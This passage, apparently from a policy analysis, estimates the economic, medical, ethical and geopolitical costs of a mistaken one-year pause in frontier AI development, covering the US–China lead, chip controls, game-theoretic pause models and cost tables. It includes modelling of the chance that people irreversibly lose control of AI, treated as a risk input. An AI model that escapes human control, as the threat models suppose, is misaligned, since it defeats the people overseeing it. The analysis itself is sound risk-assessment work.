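so each second of delay would cost about 10²⁹ lives. Even with the lower estimate, the lives forgone in a year outnumber the 62 million deaths by about 16 trillion to one.

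These numbers hold only if a one-year pause delays the settlement of space by a full year. Over such a long period, something other than today's AI research could easily determine the date, in which case the pause might cause almost no delay. The numbers also require a discount rate near zero. The supercluster is more than 100 million light-years across, so settlers would need tens of millions of years to fill it, and at a discount rate of 3% a year, lives at the end of that period would count for almost nothing. Utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, usually reject such discounting.

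### Why safety first doesn't cancel the cost

Delay causes an enormous loss in absolute terms, but that loss is a tiny share of the future's potential value. Galaxies last for billions of years. If civilization could last one billion, a one-year delay would lose one billionth of its potential. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 1% of that potential in expectation, which is equivalent to avoiding ten million years of delay. Bostrom therefore concluded in 2003 that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed.

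Many writers cite Nick Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste when they discuss the loss that extinction would cause. But the term properly refers to the cost of delay, as *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes. A mistaken pause prevents no extinction, so its only effect is delay.

Suppose the evidence suggests that a one-year pause would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. For a future of a billion years, that reduction is worth a thousand years of delay, so the pause is an excellent bet. If it later turns out that there was never any danger, the pause did not lower the risk, and the year of delay still loses 10²¹ lives on the lower estimate. Putting safety first can justify the decision to pause, but it doesn't reduce the loss from a false alarm.

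A mistaken pause can offset this loss only if it happens to lower some other risk of extinction. A reduction of one in a billion would cancel the whole loss, while an increase of the same size would double it. Bostrom mentions one way a pause could increase the risk, by leaving people exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have helped prevent. Nobody can measure changes in risk this small, so on an impersonal view it may be impossible to tell whether a mistaken pause had a net cost.

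Barnett objects to basing policy on such calculations. He points out that people don't accept a devastating war because of its predicted benefits over the next billion years, since nobody can make such predictions. He also argues that AI systems that wiped out humanity might settle space themselves, so the disaster, unlike an asteroid impact, wouldn't leave the universe empty. Others reply that these systems might not be conscious, which Barnett doubts.

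The argument about AI settlers concerns how bad a real disaster would be, so it doesn't affect the estimated loss from a false alarm. The argument about prediction does affect that estimate, because someone who can't foresee the effects of a pause over a billion years has no reason to trust the figure of 10²¹ lives.

Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view in his 2003 paper. He wrote that if people alive today have some chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits of settling space, a utilitarian with this view should put more emphasis on speed, because those people have to live long enough to benefit. His 2026 paper therefore departs less from his earlier work than Häggström suggests.

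A person who is unsure which view is right can't sensibly average the two totals. With 99.9% confidence in the person-affecting view and 0.1% in the impersonal one, the average cost of a one-year delay would be about 10¹⁸ lives, and practically all of it would come from the view the person considers almost certainly wrong. Bostrom alludes to an alternative called a moral parliament, in which each ethical view gets votes in proportion to its plausibility. Such a parliament could decide whether to pause, but it wouldn't produce a single figure for the cost. An estimator who takes both views seriously should therefore give a separate total for each.

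## Estimating what is lost to rival states

A country that pauses while a rival keeps working may lose ground, and neither growth figures nor death counts capture that loss. An estimator can estimate this loss in four steps: measure the country's current lead, estimate how many months of it the pause would use up, estimate how much the change in position would alter military, economic or political outcomes, and put a value on those outcomes. Measurements exist only for the first step, and they conflict.

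### How far ahead the United States is

Evaluators usually measure a lead by giving American and Chinese models the same tests. They find the American model that matches the best Chinese one and count the months between the two releases. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

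A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, came closer. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it is about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

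The most recent figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it matched an American model within 93 days on one index, but trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in October it had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. The measured gap therefore depends partly on which American model is used for comparison.

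| Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber tasks (CAISI) | About 4 months |
| Average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, one index (EconoTimes) | About 3 months |

These figures measure how long ago an American company released an equally good model, not how long a Chinese company will need to match today's best one. If American progress has doubled in speed, as METR's November estimate for Anthropic's models suggests, a Chinese company still moving at the old speed would need sixteen months to cover eight months of recent American progress. The comparisons also leave out any stronger unreleased models on either side.

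### Why tests, chips and deployment give different answers

Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models are 8–10 months behind on private tests but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. This comparison is relevant to rival states because many of the leading open models are Chinese.

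Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2's programs passed 42% of the hidden checks, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both averaged about 97% on three mathematics contests, but scores that close to the maximum can't show how far apart the models are.

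Gaps stated in percent have the same problem, because an estimator can't convert them into months without knowing how quickly scores on the underlying tests rise. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives about 3% in October.

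The estimated gap depends just as much on the choice of task. In July, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 came second only to Claude Fable 5 on a private test of office work, with 1,543 points to 1,574, although it needed nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026)). The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared its hacking ability with that of American models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026)). An estimator would therefore find near parity if the concern is software exports but a wide gap if it is cyberattacks.

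A country's chip supply is a separate measure of its strength. A country with ten times as many chips as a rival can run ten times as many copies of the same model and train the next one sooner. This advantage may not show up in test scores until later.

A country with weaker models can still lead in deployment, meaning how widely people use AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with dozens of Chinese developers that are strong enough to change the economics of AI. Economic strength may depend more on use than on having the best model. At the rate of progress Merali measured, an eight-month lead cuts the time per task by only about 5%, far less than people gain from first getting access to a model. A country eight months behind could easily make up for that by getting more of its companies to use AI.

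### The November rule on remote access to chips

US export controls already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries' data centers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, says a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

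Under the rule, exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than companies use to train a frontier model. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

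Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects each release to take twelve months or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought as large an improvement as before, Moonshot would advance at half its former speed, and an American lead of eight months would grow to fourteen within a year.

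Chinese developers also face limits on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. American companies have responded with safeguards, which one of The Business Times' sources says have helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. The same source says the chip rule could push the model into 2027.

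The rule may slow China less than this suggests. Z.ai's latest model, GLM-5.4, has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models about three to four times that size. Enforcement is also uncertain. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group tests one scenario in which Washington bargains over the controls and another in which it enforces them strictly, but considers an outcome between the two more likely.

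### How much of the lead a pause uses up

During a pause, the leader stands still and the rival closes the gap at its own speed:

lead after the pause = lead before − rival's speed × length of the pause.

Suppose a country with an eight-month lead pauses for six months while its rival keeps advancing at the leader's normal speed. The lead shrinks to two months. If the pause lasts twelve months, the rival catches up after eight months and finishes four months ahead.

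If the rival slows to half speed because it depended on copying the leader's newest models, it gains three months on the leader during a six-month pause and six months during a twelve-month pause, so the leader stays ahead in both cases.

The lead lost to the pause also depends on what would have happened without it. If chip controls would have held the rival to half speed anyway, the leader would have pulled further ahead by continuing to work. After a year its lead would have been fourteen months instead of two, so the leader lost twelve months of lead by pausing.

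| Pause | Rival's speed during the pause | Lead afterwards | Lead lost if the rival would otherwise have gone at full speed | Lead lost if the rival would have gone at half speed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Full | 2 months | 6 months | – |
| 12 months | Full | Rival is 4 months ahead | 12 months | – |
| 6 months | Half | 5 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | Half | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |

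Strict chip controls therefore make a pause safer without reducing what the leader loses by pausing. If its rival moved at half speed, the leader could pause for six months of every year and still keep an eight-month lead, but it would give up the larger lead it could have built without pausing.

How much a rival slows down when it can no longer copy depends on its other routes to the frontier. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models people who are refused access to an AI model and look for a substitute through independent research, theft, distillation or a foreign release. If each route has a constant chance of success per month and the routes are independent, those chances can be added together. Suppose a rival would need sixteen months on average to reach the frontier through its own research alone, and sixteen through copying alone. With both routes open, it would need eight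 on average, so losing one doubles the time.

But a halt to training doesn't immediately stop a rival from copying, because the leader's existing models stay online. Suppose the rival can copy at full speed until it is two months behind and must then rely on its own research at half speed. In a six-month pause, it copies at full speed throughout, and the lead shrinks to two months, just as it would if the rival didn't depend on copying. In a twelve-month pause, the rival finishes one month ahead, rather than the four it would gain if it didn't depend on copying.

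The leader may also make up some of the lost time afterwards by using the chips and methods that accumulated during the pause. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause delays the leader's final milestone by only about five months. A leader that started eight months ahead would be behind when the pause ended, but would still reach that milestone about three months before a rival working at full speed. If the government also stopped data-center construction, the leader would lose this advantage.

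### When allies or all major powers pause

The worked example assumes that one country pauses alone. Only American models have been at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023, so a pause by the United States and its allies would shrink the lead over China by about as much as an American pause would. With allies taking part, companies couldn't escape the pause by moving to an allied country, and the allies could slow the rival by restricting chip exports together. But companies might not be able to organize a joint pause themselves. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between them raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

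If every major power pauses and complies, no country loses its lead, so the remaining danger is cheating. If there is a 20% chance that a rival secretly works at 30% of its normal speed throughout a twelve-month pause, the expected loss is 0.7 months, which is 20% of the 3.6 months the rival would gain by cheating. A country that is allowed to keep buying chips may even end such a pause stronger than a rival that isn't.

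The Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that the United States and China were still racing in September to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks.

### A model of when two countries would agree to pause

Critics of a moratorium often say that each country would do better by racing whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to show that this isn't always true. Two countries each choose to race or to pause, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries get −C. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none. (A country that pauses can still win, but it is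 slower.)

Racing against a paused rival multiplies a country's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A country that expects its rival to pause should pause too if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The table applies this formula, and a similar one for a rival that races, to a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ at 0.1. Each entry is the lowest C at which the country pauses.

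| | Equal countries | Leader has a 73% chance of winning | Leader has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.4 | Always |
| Rival pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Leader pauses even if the rival races | 8.9 | 4.3 | Always |
| Rival pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 13.4 | 17.7 |

In the middle column, both countries race if losing control is twice as bad as winning is good (C = 2). If C is 3, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and otherwise races. If C is 5, the leader pauses regardless and the rival pauses too. In the last column, if C is 2, the leader pauses and the rival races to overtake it.

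An agreement is easier to reach if winning matters less or if the countries are less sure how to build superintelligence. For equal countries, lowering W to 0.7 or raising σ to 0.2 reduces the threshold for a joint pause from 1.6 to about 0.8.

The 15% risk is loosely based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If the risk is 5% instead, the threshold for equal countries rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues also argue that leaders are coming to see a loss of control as more harmful, citing polls, expert statements and new government institutes. This evidence shows rising concern, but C can't be estimated from it. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

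The two countries in the model choose only once, can't choose only to slow down, and know exactly how far apart they are. The contest ends when one of them succeeds, there are no other competitors, and neither has to verify what the other is doing. The model also leaves out elections and other domestic politics.

The model can also illustrate a mistaken pause, though the paper doesn't use it that way. Its 15% figure sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds, so modeling a false alarm means removing the danger but keeping the speed. With that change, a leader with a 73% chance of winning drops to 38% if it pauses alone. It loses 35% of the value of winning if the winner takes all, but 7% if W is 0.2. If both countries pause, the leader's chance stays at 73%.

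### Would a lost lead be decisive?

The usual argument that a lead in AI would be decisive is that the first country to achieve recursive self-improvement would keep pulling ahead until its rival could no longer compete or defend itself. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, says a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It points to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment.

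Others, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum in a 2025 paper against racing, doubt that the first country to succeed would gain lasting control. Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. The United States had them for four years before the Soviet Union did but did not gain lasting dominance, although it had few bombs at first.

Countries may also be able to recover from a lost lead. If Chinese companies could stay within about a year of the frontier by learning from American models, American companies could learn from Chinese ones. That might be easier, since several of the best Chinese models are free to download. Since 2023, the American lead has varied between four and fourteen months, a wider swing than a six-month pause would cause, without any obvious shift in world power. But AI was much less useful to armies and intelligence agencies for most of that time, so a similar swing could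 matter more in future.

### What a false alarm implies about the race

If the feared runaway acceleration was never coming, the argument that a few months decide everything is also weaker.

Suppose the amount of research a country's AI can do doubles once a year. An eight-month lead then means the country can do about 1.6 times as much research as its rival, and a pause that uses up six of those months reduces this to 1.1 times. If the amount doubles every month, as it might in a runaway acceleration, the same lead means 256 times as much research, and the pause reduces that to 4 times. Someone who thinks such an acceleration won't happen can't use the larger numbers to show that a pause would be ruinous.

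American policy debates often connect the likelihood of recursive self-improvement to the importance of keeping the lead over rival states. Rhodium Group treats recursive self-improvement as central to the debate over chip controls. An official could reasonably believe that it is likely and that the lead is therefore vital. But an estimate of the losses from a false alarm has to assume that the alarm was false.

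There are three exceptions. The acceleration might have come and been harmless, in which case the lead was as valuable as people thought. Suppose 30% of false alarms are of this kind and a lost lead has a 20% chance of being decisive in them, compared with 1% in the rest. The average chance is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%,

about a third of what an estimator would get by assuming an acceleration every time.

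Some advantages don't depend on an acceleration in AI progress. If a country's AI finds software flaws a few months before its rival's does, its hackers can use them before anyone fixes them. A rival that wrongly expects an acceleration might also take dangerous risks because it sees a pause as its one chance to get ahead.

### A loss to one state and a loss to the world

Someone estimating losses for the US government would count a drop in the country's chance of winning the race as a loss, while someone adding up the effects on everyone would count it as a transfer to another country. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one country receives 1 and the other 1 − W after a safe race, so the total is 2 − W whoever wins.

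Sales work the same way. Suppose a pause moves $100 billion a year of AI sales from American to Chinese companies for two years, and 30% of that would have been profit. American shareholders lose $60 billion and Chinese shareholders gain it, so the world loses nothing unless customers end up with worse products.

The world does lose something if the rivalry becomes more expensive. If the United States spends an extra $50 billion on weapons to make up for its lost lead and China spends $50 billion to keep its gains, the world has used up $100 billion and neither country is any safer. A higher risk of war is also a loss to everyone.

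Political outcomes are harder to classify. Amodei warns that democracies that don't build AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. If people everywhere would be worse off under those powers' influence, the loss is worldwide. Suppose a lost lead has a 1% chance of bringing this about, and that people would regard the result as equal to losing 5% of world output for 30 years. If growth and discounting cancel out, the expected loss is

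0.01 × 0.05 × $126.3 trillion × 30 ≈ $1.9 trillion.

The expected loss would be $0.19 trillion if the probability were 0.1%, and $19 trillion if it were 10%. Nobody has measured this probability. A Chinese official might well consider the same change an improvement.

The rival's progress also reduces what everyone else loses. If the United States pauses for a year and China continues at full speed from eight months behind, Chinese companies reach the old frontier after eight months and then pass it, so the world's best models arrive eight months late instead of twelve. If AI would have raised growth to 4% for ten years, and people everywhere can use the Chinese models, the cost of lost growth falls from about $13 trillion to $9 trillion. An estimate that assumes both a fast-moving rival and a full year of lost growth worldwide therefore overstates the loss. At half speed, China would need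 sixteen months to catch up, so the world would wait the full year.

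## Adding the costs up and finding which assumptions matter most

An analyst can't simply add up the estimates for lost growth, a short-run shock, deaths and a lost lead, because some of them cover the same loss and there is no agreed price for a month of lost lead.

### Losses that overlap

The biggest overlaps come from counting share prices. For a two-year pause, the investor's forecast in *financial costs of an ai pause* lists lost AI revenue with a present value of $112 trillion, an "implied" fall of $840 trillion in the AI sector's market value, and an immediate fall of $20 trillion in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. All three come from the same lost sales, so adding them would count those sales three times. The forecast values the whole index at only $72 trillion before the pause, so the $840 trillion can't be a fall in share prices. That figure is 7.5 times the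 lost revenue, so the investor's program may have applied a price-to-sales ratio to thirteen years of sales at once.

An analyst who has already estimated lost output should leave share prices out, except for the spending that shareholders cut because they feel poorer.

Deaths can also be counted twice, once as a number of deaths and once as a dollar value. A table can show both, but only the dollar value belongs in the sum. The lost wages of people who die may also overlap with lost growth, though usually only slightly. For example, if 2.7 million people die and each would have produced the world average of about $15,400 a year for another ten years, the overlap is about $0.4 trillion.

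Curing single diseases would prevent some of the same deaths as ending ageing, so the analyst should weight the two outcomes by their probabilities, as in the earlier count of 2.8 million deaths.

The combined loss from a delay can also exceed the sum of the separate losses. Jones measures income and survival in the same unit, the utility of a year of life. With a utility curvature of 2, delaying AI by one year loses the equivalent of 0.65 years of today's consumption if AI would raise growth from 2% to 10%. If AI would instead halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the same formulas give a loss of 2.17 years, partly because they also count children born to the survivors. If AI would do both, the loss is 2.95 years, slightly more than the sum of 2.82, because a year of life is worth more to a richer person.

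### Why the lost lead stays on its own line

When one country loses its lead in AI, another often gains, and nobody has measured the chance that the lost lead would be decisive. In the earlier example, the estimated loss ranged from $0.19 trillion to $19 trillion depending on the chance assumed. An analyst who included such a guess in the total would hide it among better-supported numbers.

Even a lead measured in months can be misleading. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two countries that both honor a pause while their compute keeps growing. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up by cheating. After two years it would need less than six, although neither country has advanced. Both countries have become less secure, which the lead in months doesn't show.

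### A one-year pause in three cases

The table combines the earlier estimates for a one-year halt to training. In all three cases, the pause ends on time, only people alive now count, and a dollar is worth the same to everyone. The discount rate for lost output is 3%.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Pass-through | 0.3 | 0.44 | 1 |
| World growth with AI, for ten years | 3.07% a year | 4% | 13% |
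| Growth lost per year of delay | $0.8 trillion | $13 trillion | $193 trillion |
| Chance that AI would have ended ageing | 1% | 20% | 90% |
| Share of people that treatment would reach | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Deaths if AI only improves ordinary medicine | 34,000 | 300,000 | 4 million |
| Value of preventing one death | $1.7 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| **Results** | | | |
| Lost growth | $0.24 trillion | $5.7 trillion | $193 trillion |
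| Short-run shock | $0.15 trillion | $0.4 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Expected deaths | 120,000 | 2.7 million | 50.6 million |
| Value of those deaths | $0.2 trillion | $13.5 trillion | $506 trillion |
| **Total** | **$0.6 trillion** | **$20 trillion** | **$700 trillion** |
| Lead lost (separate) | 0.7 months | 6 months | 12 months |

In the middle case, a delay of 0.44 years costs 0.44 × $13 trillion = $5.7 trillion in lost growth. The earlier estimate of 2.5 million deaths from ageing already includes the 20% chance of success. In the other 80% of cases, AI only improves ordinary medicine. The earlier figure of 380,000 deaths for all diseases was for a delay of about 0.55 years. At 0.44 years it falls to about 300,000, and 80% of that is 240,000. Each death counts as 20 lost years at $250,000 a year.

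Most of these deaths would happen years from now, but the table doesn't discount them, because rising incomes increase the money value of a life about as fast as a 3% discount rate reduces it.

In the low case for lost lead, every major power pauses, with a small chance of cheating. In the middle case, the United States pauses alone, and its rival slows to half speed because the rival has less to copy. In the high case, chip controls would have held the rival to half speed even without a pause.

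The middle total is about 16% of a year's world output, and two thirds of it comes from deaths. The shock is a minor part of the total except in the low case. In testimony to the US Senate, West (2026) put this year's planned spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at about $700 billion. That is less than 0.6% of world output, so even canceling all of it would add little to the middle total.

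The high total is more than a thousand times the low one, but neither is a forecast or a strict limit. Each assumes that every input is near the same end of its range. The inputs are probably related, as in the lung cancer example, so that is more likely than it would be if they were independent.

Neither the 0.28% nor the 97% threshold for acceptable extinction risk belongs in the table, since both compare having AI with never having it.

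### Which inputs move the total most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time. It ranks the inputs by the ratio of the highest total each one produces to the lowest.

| Input | Range | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose lives count | People alive now, or all possible people | $20 trillion, or more than 10²⁰ lives | No common unit |
| Years each person would gain from an end to ageing | 20 to 1,400 | $20 trillion to $870 trillion | 44 |
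| Chance that AI would have ended ageing | 1% to 90% | $8 trillion to $61 trillion | 7.5 |
| World growth with AI | 3.07% to 13% a year | $14 trillion to $99 trillion | 7 |
| Chance that the pause lasts 30 years | 0% to 5% | $20 trillion to $81 trillion | 4 |
| Pass-through | 0.3 to 1 | $13 trillion to $44 trillion | 3.3 |
| Value of preventing one death | $1.7 million to $10 million | $11 trillion to $33 trillion | 3 |
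| Discount rate | 5% to 0% | $12 trillion to $21 trillion | 1.7 |
| Curvature of income | 3 to none | $17 trillion to $20 trillion | 1.1 |

The most important assumption is the ethical view. An impersonal view, which also counts people who don't yet exist, gives a total that depends on settling space and can't sensibly be expressed in money. If only people alive now count, the number of years of life they would gain matters most.

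Growth would rank second among the priced inputs if its range were wider. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to yearly growth. It traces the gap to three disagreements: whether AI can do work that has no clear measure of success, whether regulation and habit will slow its adoption, and whether it can automate discovery. With growth of 30% a year, the middle total rises to about $530 trillion. The disagreement about discovery affects several inputs, because AI that makes discoveries would raise growth, speed up medicine and make an end to ageing more likely.

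Each percentage point of probability that the pause lasts 30 years adds about $12 trillion to the estimated cost. This assumes that the pass-through for the long pause is 0.95 and that nobody else develops the missing treatments in the meantime. If others did, the increase would be smaller.

The discount rate and curvature rank last only because the middle case is moderate. If each person saved would have gained 1,400 years, a 3% discount rate cuts the total from $870 trillion to $27 trillion. If AI would have brought growth of 30% a year, the growth lost to a one-year delay is $1,170 trillion in plain dollars, but with a curvature of 2 it is worth about $99 trillion at today's standard of living.

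A lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on how AI affects death rates. In one of Jones's examples, where AI brings unlimited wealth and curvature is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves them.

Varying all the inputs at once can capture such interactions. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) does this for a related problem. Its central inputs imply that the United States should spend 15.8% of its output each year on making AI safer. Halving either the assumed risk or the value of a life lowers this to 8.3%. When Jones draws the uncertain inputs at random many times (Monte Carlo simulation), the average is just over 8%, about half the result for the central inputs, so relying on a single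 central case can be misleading.

Jones draws each input independently. An analyst estimating the cost of a mistaken pause should instead draw growth and medical progress jointly, because independent draws would produce too many scenarios in which AI ends ageing but barely affects the economy.

The investor's forecast is much less sensitive, because it measures only the immediate fall in share prices. The S&P 500 falls by 22.5% if AI is one technology among several and by 31.8% if it is the main source of growth. Strict rules after the pause increase the fall from 24.5% to 30.3%. The length of the pause hardly matters, since a one-year pause lowers the index by 27.5% and a four-year pause by 29.6%. The investor assumes that price-to-earnings ratios depend mainly on predicted growth and interest rates.

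### When a small chance dominates the average

Suppose an analyst gives the low case a probability of 50%, the middle case 40% and the high case 10%. The average cost is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 700 ≈ $78 trillion.

The high case contributes $70 trillion of this average, although there is a 90% chance that the cost would be $20 trillion or less. Lowering the probability of the high case from 10% to 1%, and moving the difference to the middle case, reduces the average to about $17 trillion. No available evidence can settle whether 10% or 1% is right.

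There are good reasons to give the high case its full weight. A one-in-ten chance of losing $700 trillion is a serious cost, and an analyst who reported only the most likely case would leave it out. Including it is also consistent with the reasoning of the many people who favor a pause because of a small chance of an enormous disaster. Jones told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that even a 1% risk justifies economically large action. Someone who accepts that argument can't dismiss a 1% chance of an enormous benefit just because the chance is small.

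One argument against letting the high case decide is that it relies on the least tested number in the calculation, the probability that AI ends ageing. A forecaster can check a claimed 30% chance of rain against many past days, but there is no such record for AI that ends ageing. The calculation also needs the probability that applies after a false alarm, which may be much lower.

People may also value the largest gains less than the dollar totals imply. In Jones's model, if the curvature of utility is 1 or less, society would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers a higher curvature, which puts a ceiling on utility. In the earlier growth example, a 1% chance of 30% growth accounted for $12 trillion of the $15 trillion average. With a curvature of 2, the average falls to about $3 trillion, and that scenario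 accounts for less than a third of it.

Extra income is worth less to people as they get richer, but this doesn't limit the value of longer lives in the same way. With a curvature of 3, where curvature measures how quickly extra income loses value, the highest acceptable extinction risk for AI that raises growth to 10% is 1.9%. It rises to 26.5% if the AI also halves the death rate. A small chance of a large medical benefit can therefore still dominate the average, even for someone who cares little about extra wealth.

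On balance, it makes more sense to keep the high case in the average and state how much of the average depends on it. A reader who thinks this case is given too much probability can then see the estimate without it.

### What a mistaken pause still gains

The totals so far are gross costs. The net cost is lower if the pause also brings gains.

Researchers have modeled safety knowledge in more detail than any other gain. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.386, which gives a 75% probability of catastrophe. The 75% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, and other forecasts are much lower.

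A month of pause gives researchers time to learn, which reduces all later hazard. It also leaves the current model in use for another month. The value of the month is therefore

knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still.

At the start of Gan's scenario, the current model is fairly safe, and a month of research adds 0.0861 to the stock of safety knowledge, which removes about 8.3% of all later hazard. The month is worth 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 = 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about three percentage points. Later months are worth less because the current model is more dangerous by then and less hazard remains. The value also depends on how companies use their compute during the pause.

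| Use of compute during the pause | Value of a month at the start | When a pause starts to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research continues at its usual level | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| Capability researchers' compute goes to safety | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |
| All compute serves customers | 0.057 | Month 14.8 |

The best time to start a one-year pause is about month nine if the productivity of safety research triples as models improve and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful. Waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8. If only one of these two conditions holds, starting at once is best or very nearly so.

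In a complete false alarm, people were never going to lose control of AI, so this benefit is zero. But even if the fear of a runaway acceleration was mistaken, a pause might still reduce ordinary misuse, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Suppose misuse would have caused $1 trillion of damage over the 18 months, spread over time like the hazard in Gan's scenario. A well-timed one-year pause would prevent about $0.84 trillion of it if companies moved their research compute into safety, but only $0.29 trillion if they used all their compute to serve customers.

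Subtracting the $0.84 trillion of damage avoided by the pause lowers the middle total from about $20 trillion to $19 trillion. In the low case, that amount would exceed the gross cost of $0.6 trillion, so the mistaken pause would leave the world better off. However, AI weak enough to fit the low case would probably cause less damage, so there would be less to subtract.

These savings depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Even if research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start of Gan's scenario still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because companies later use their accumulated compute to move through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts in month 15 raises the probability by 7.7 points, because a dangerous model stays in use for another year. A late pause could increase misuse in the same way.

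Using the time for safety also reduces the value customers receive. Gan looks for plans that keep the monthly hazard below a set ceiling without delaying any milestone by more than a year. If regulators can count on research being as productive as expected, the plan with the smallest loss to customers, among those he considers, starts with seven and a half months of safety research. Customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. Under a plan that works even if research is 31% less productive, they lose 13%. If the alarm about loss of control was false, customers still bear this loss, and the extra protection has no benefit.

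People may also use the extra time to adapt. Suppose 10 million workers would have lost their jobs to AI, and a year's notice helps each find new work three months sooner. At average world output per person, that saves about $40 billion. The gain could disappear if companies catch up quickly after the pause. Bostrom warns that people would then face advanced AI without a chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

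### The effect on later warnings

Bostrom warns that people who think one pause was pointless might refuse another, and most totals leave out this loss of trust. He also worries that campaigns for a pause could polarize opinion, and that AI companies could respond by playing down risks and pushing safety researchers aside.

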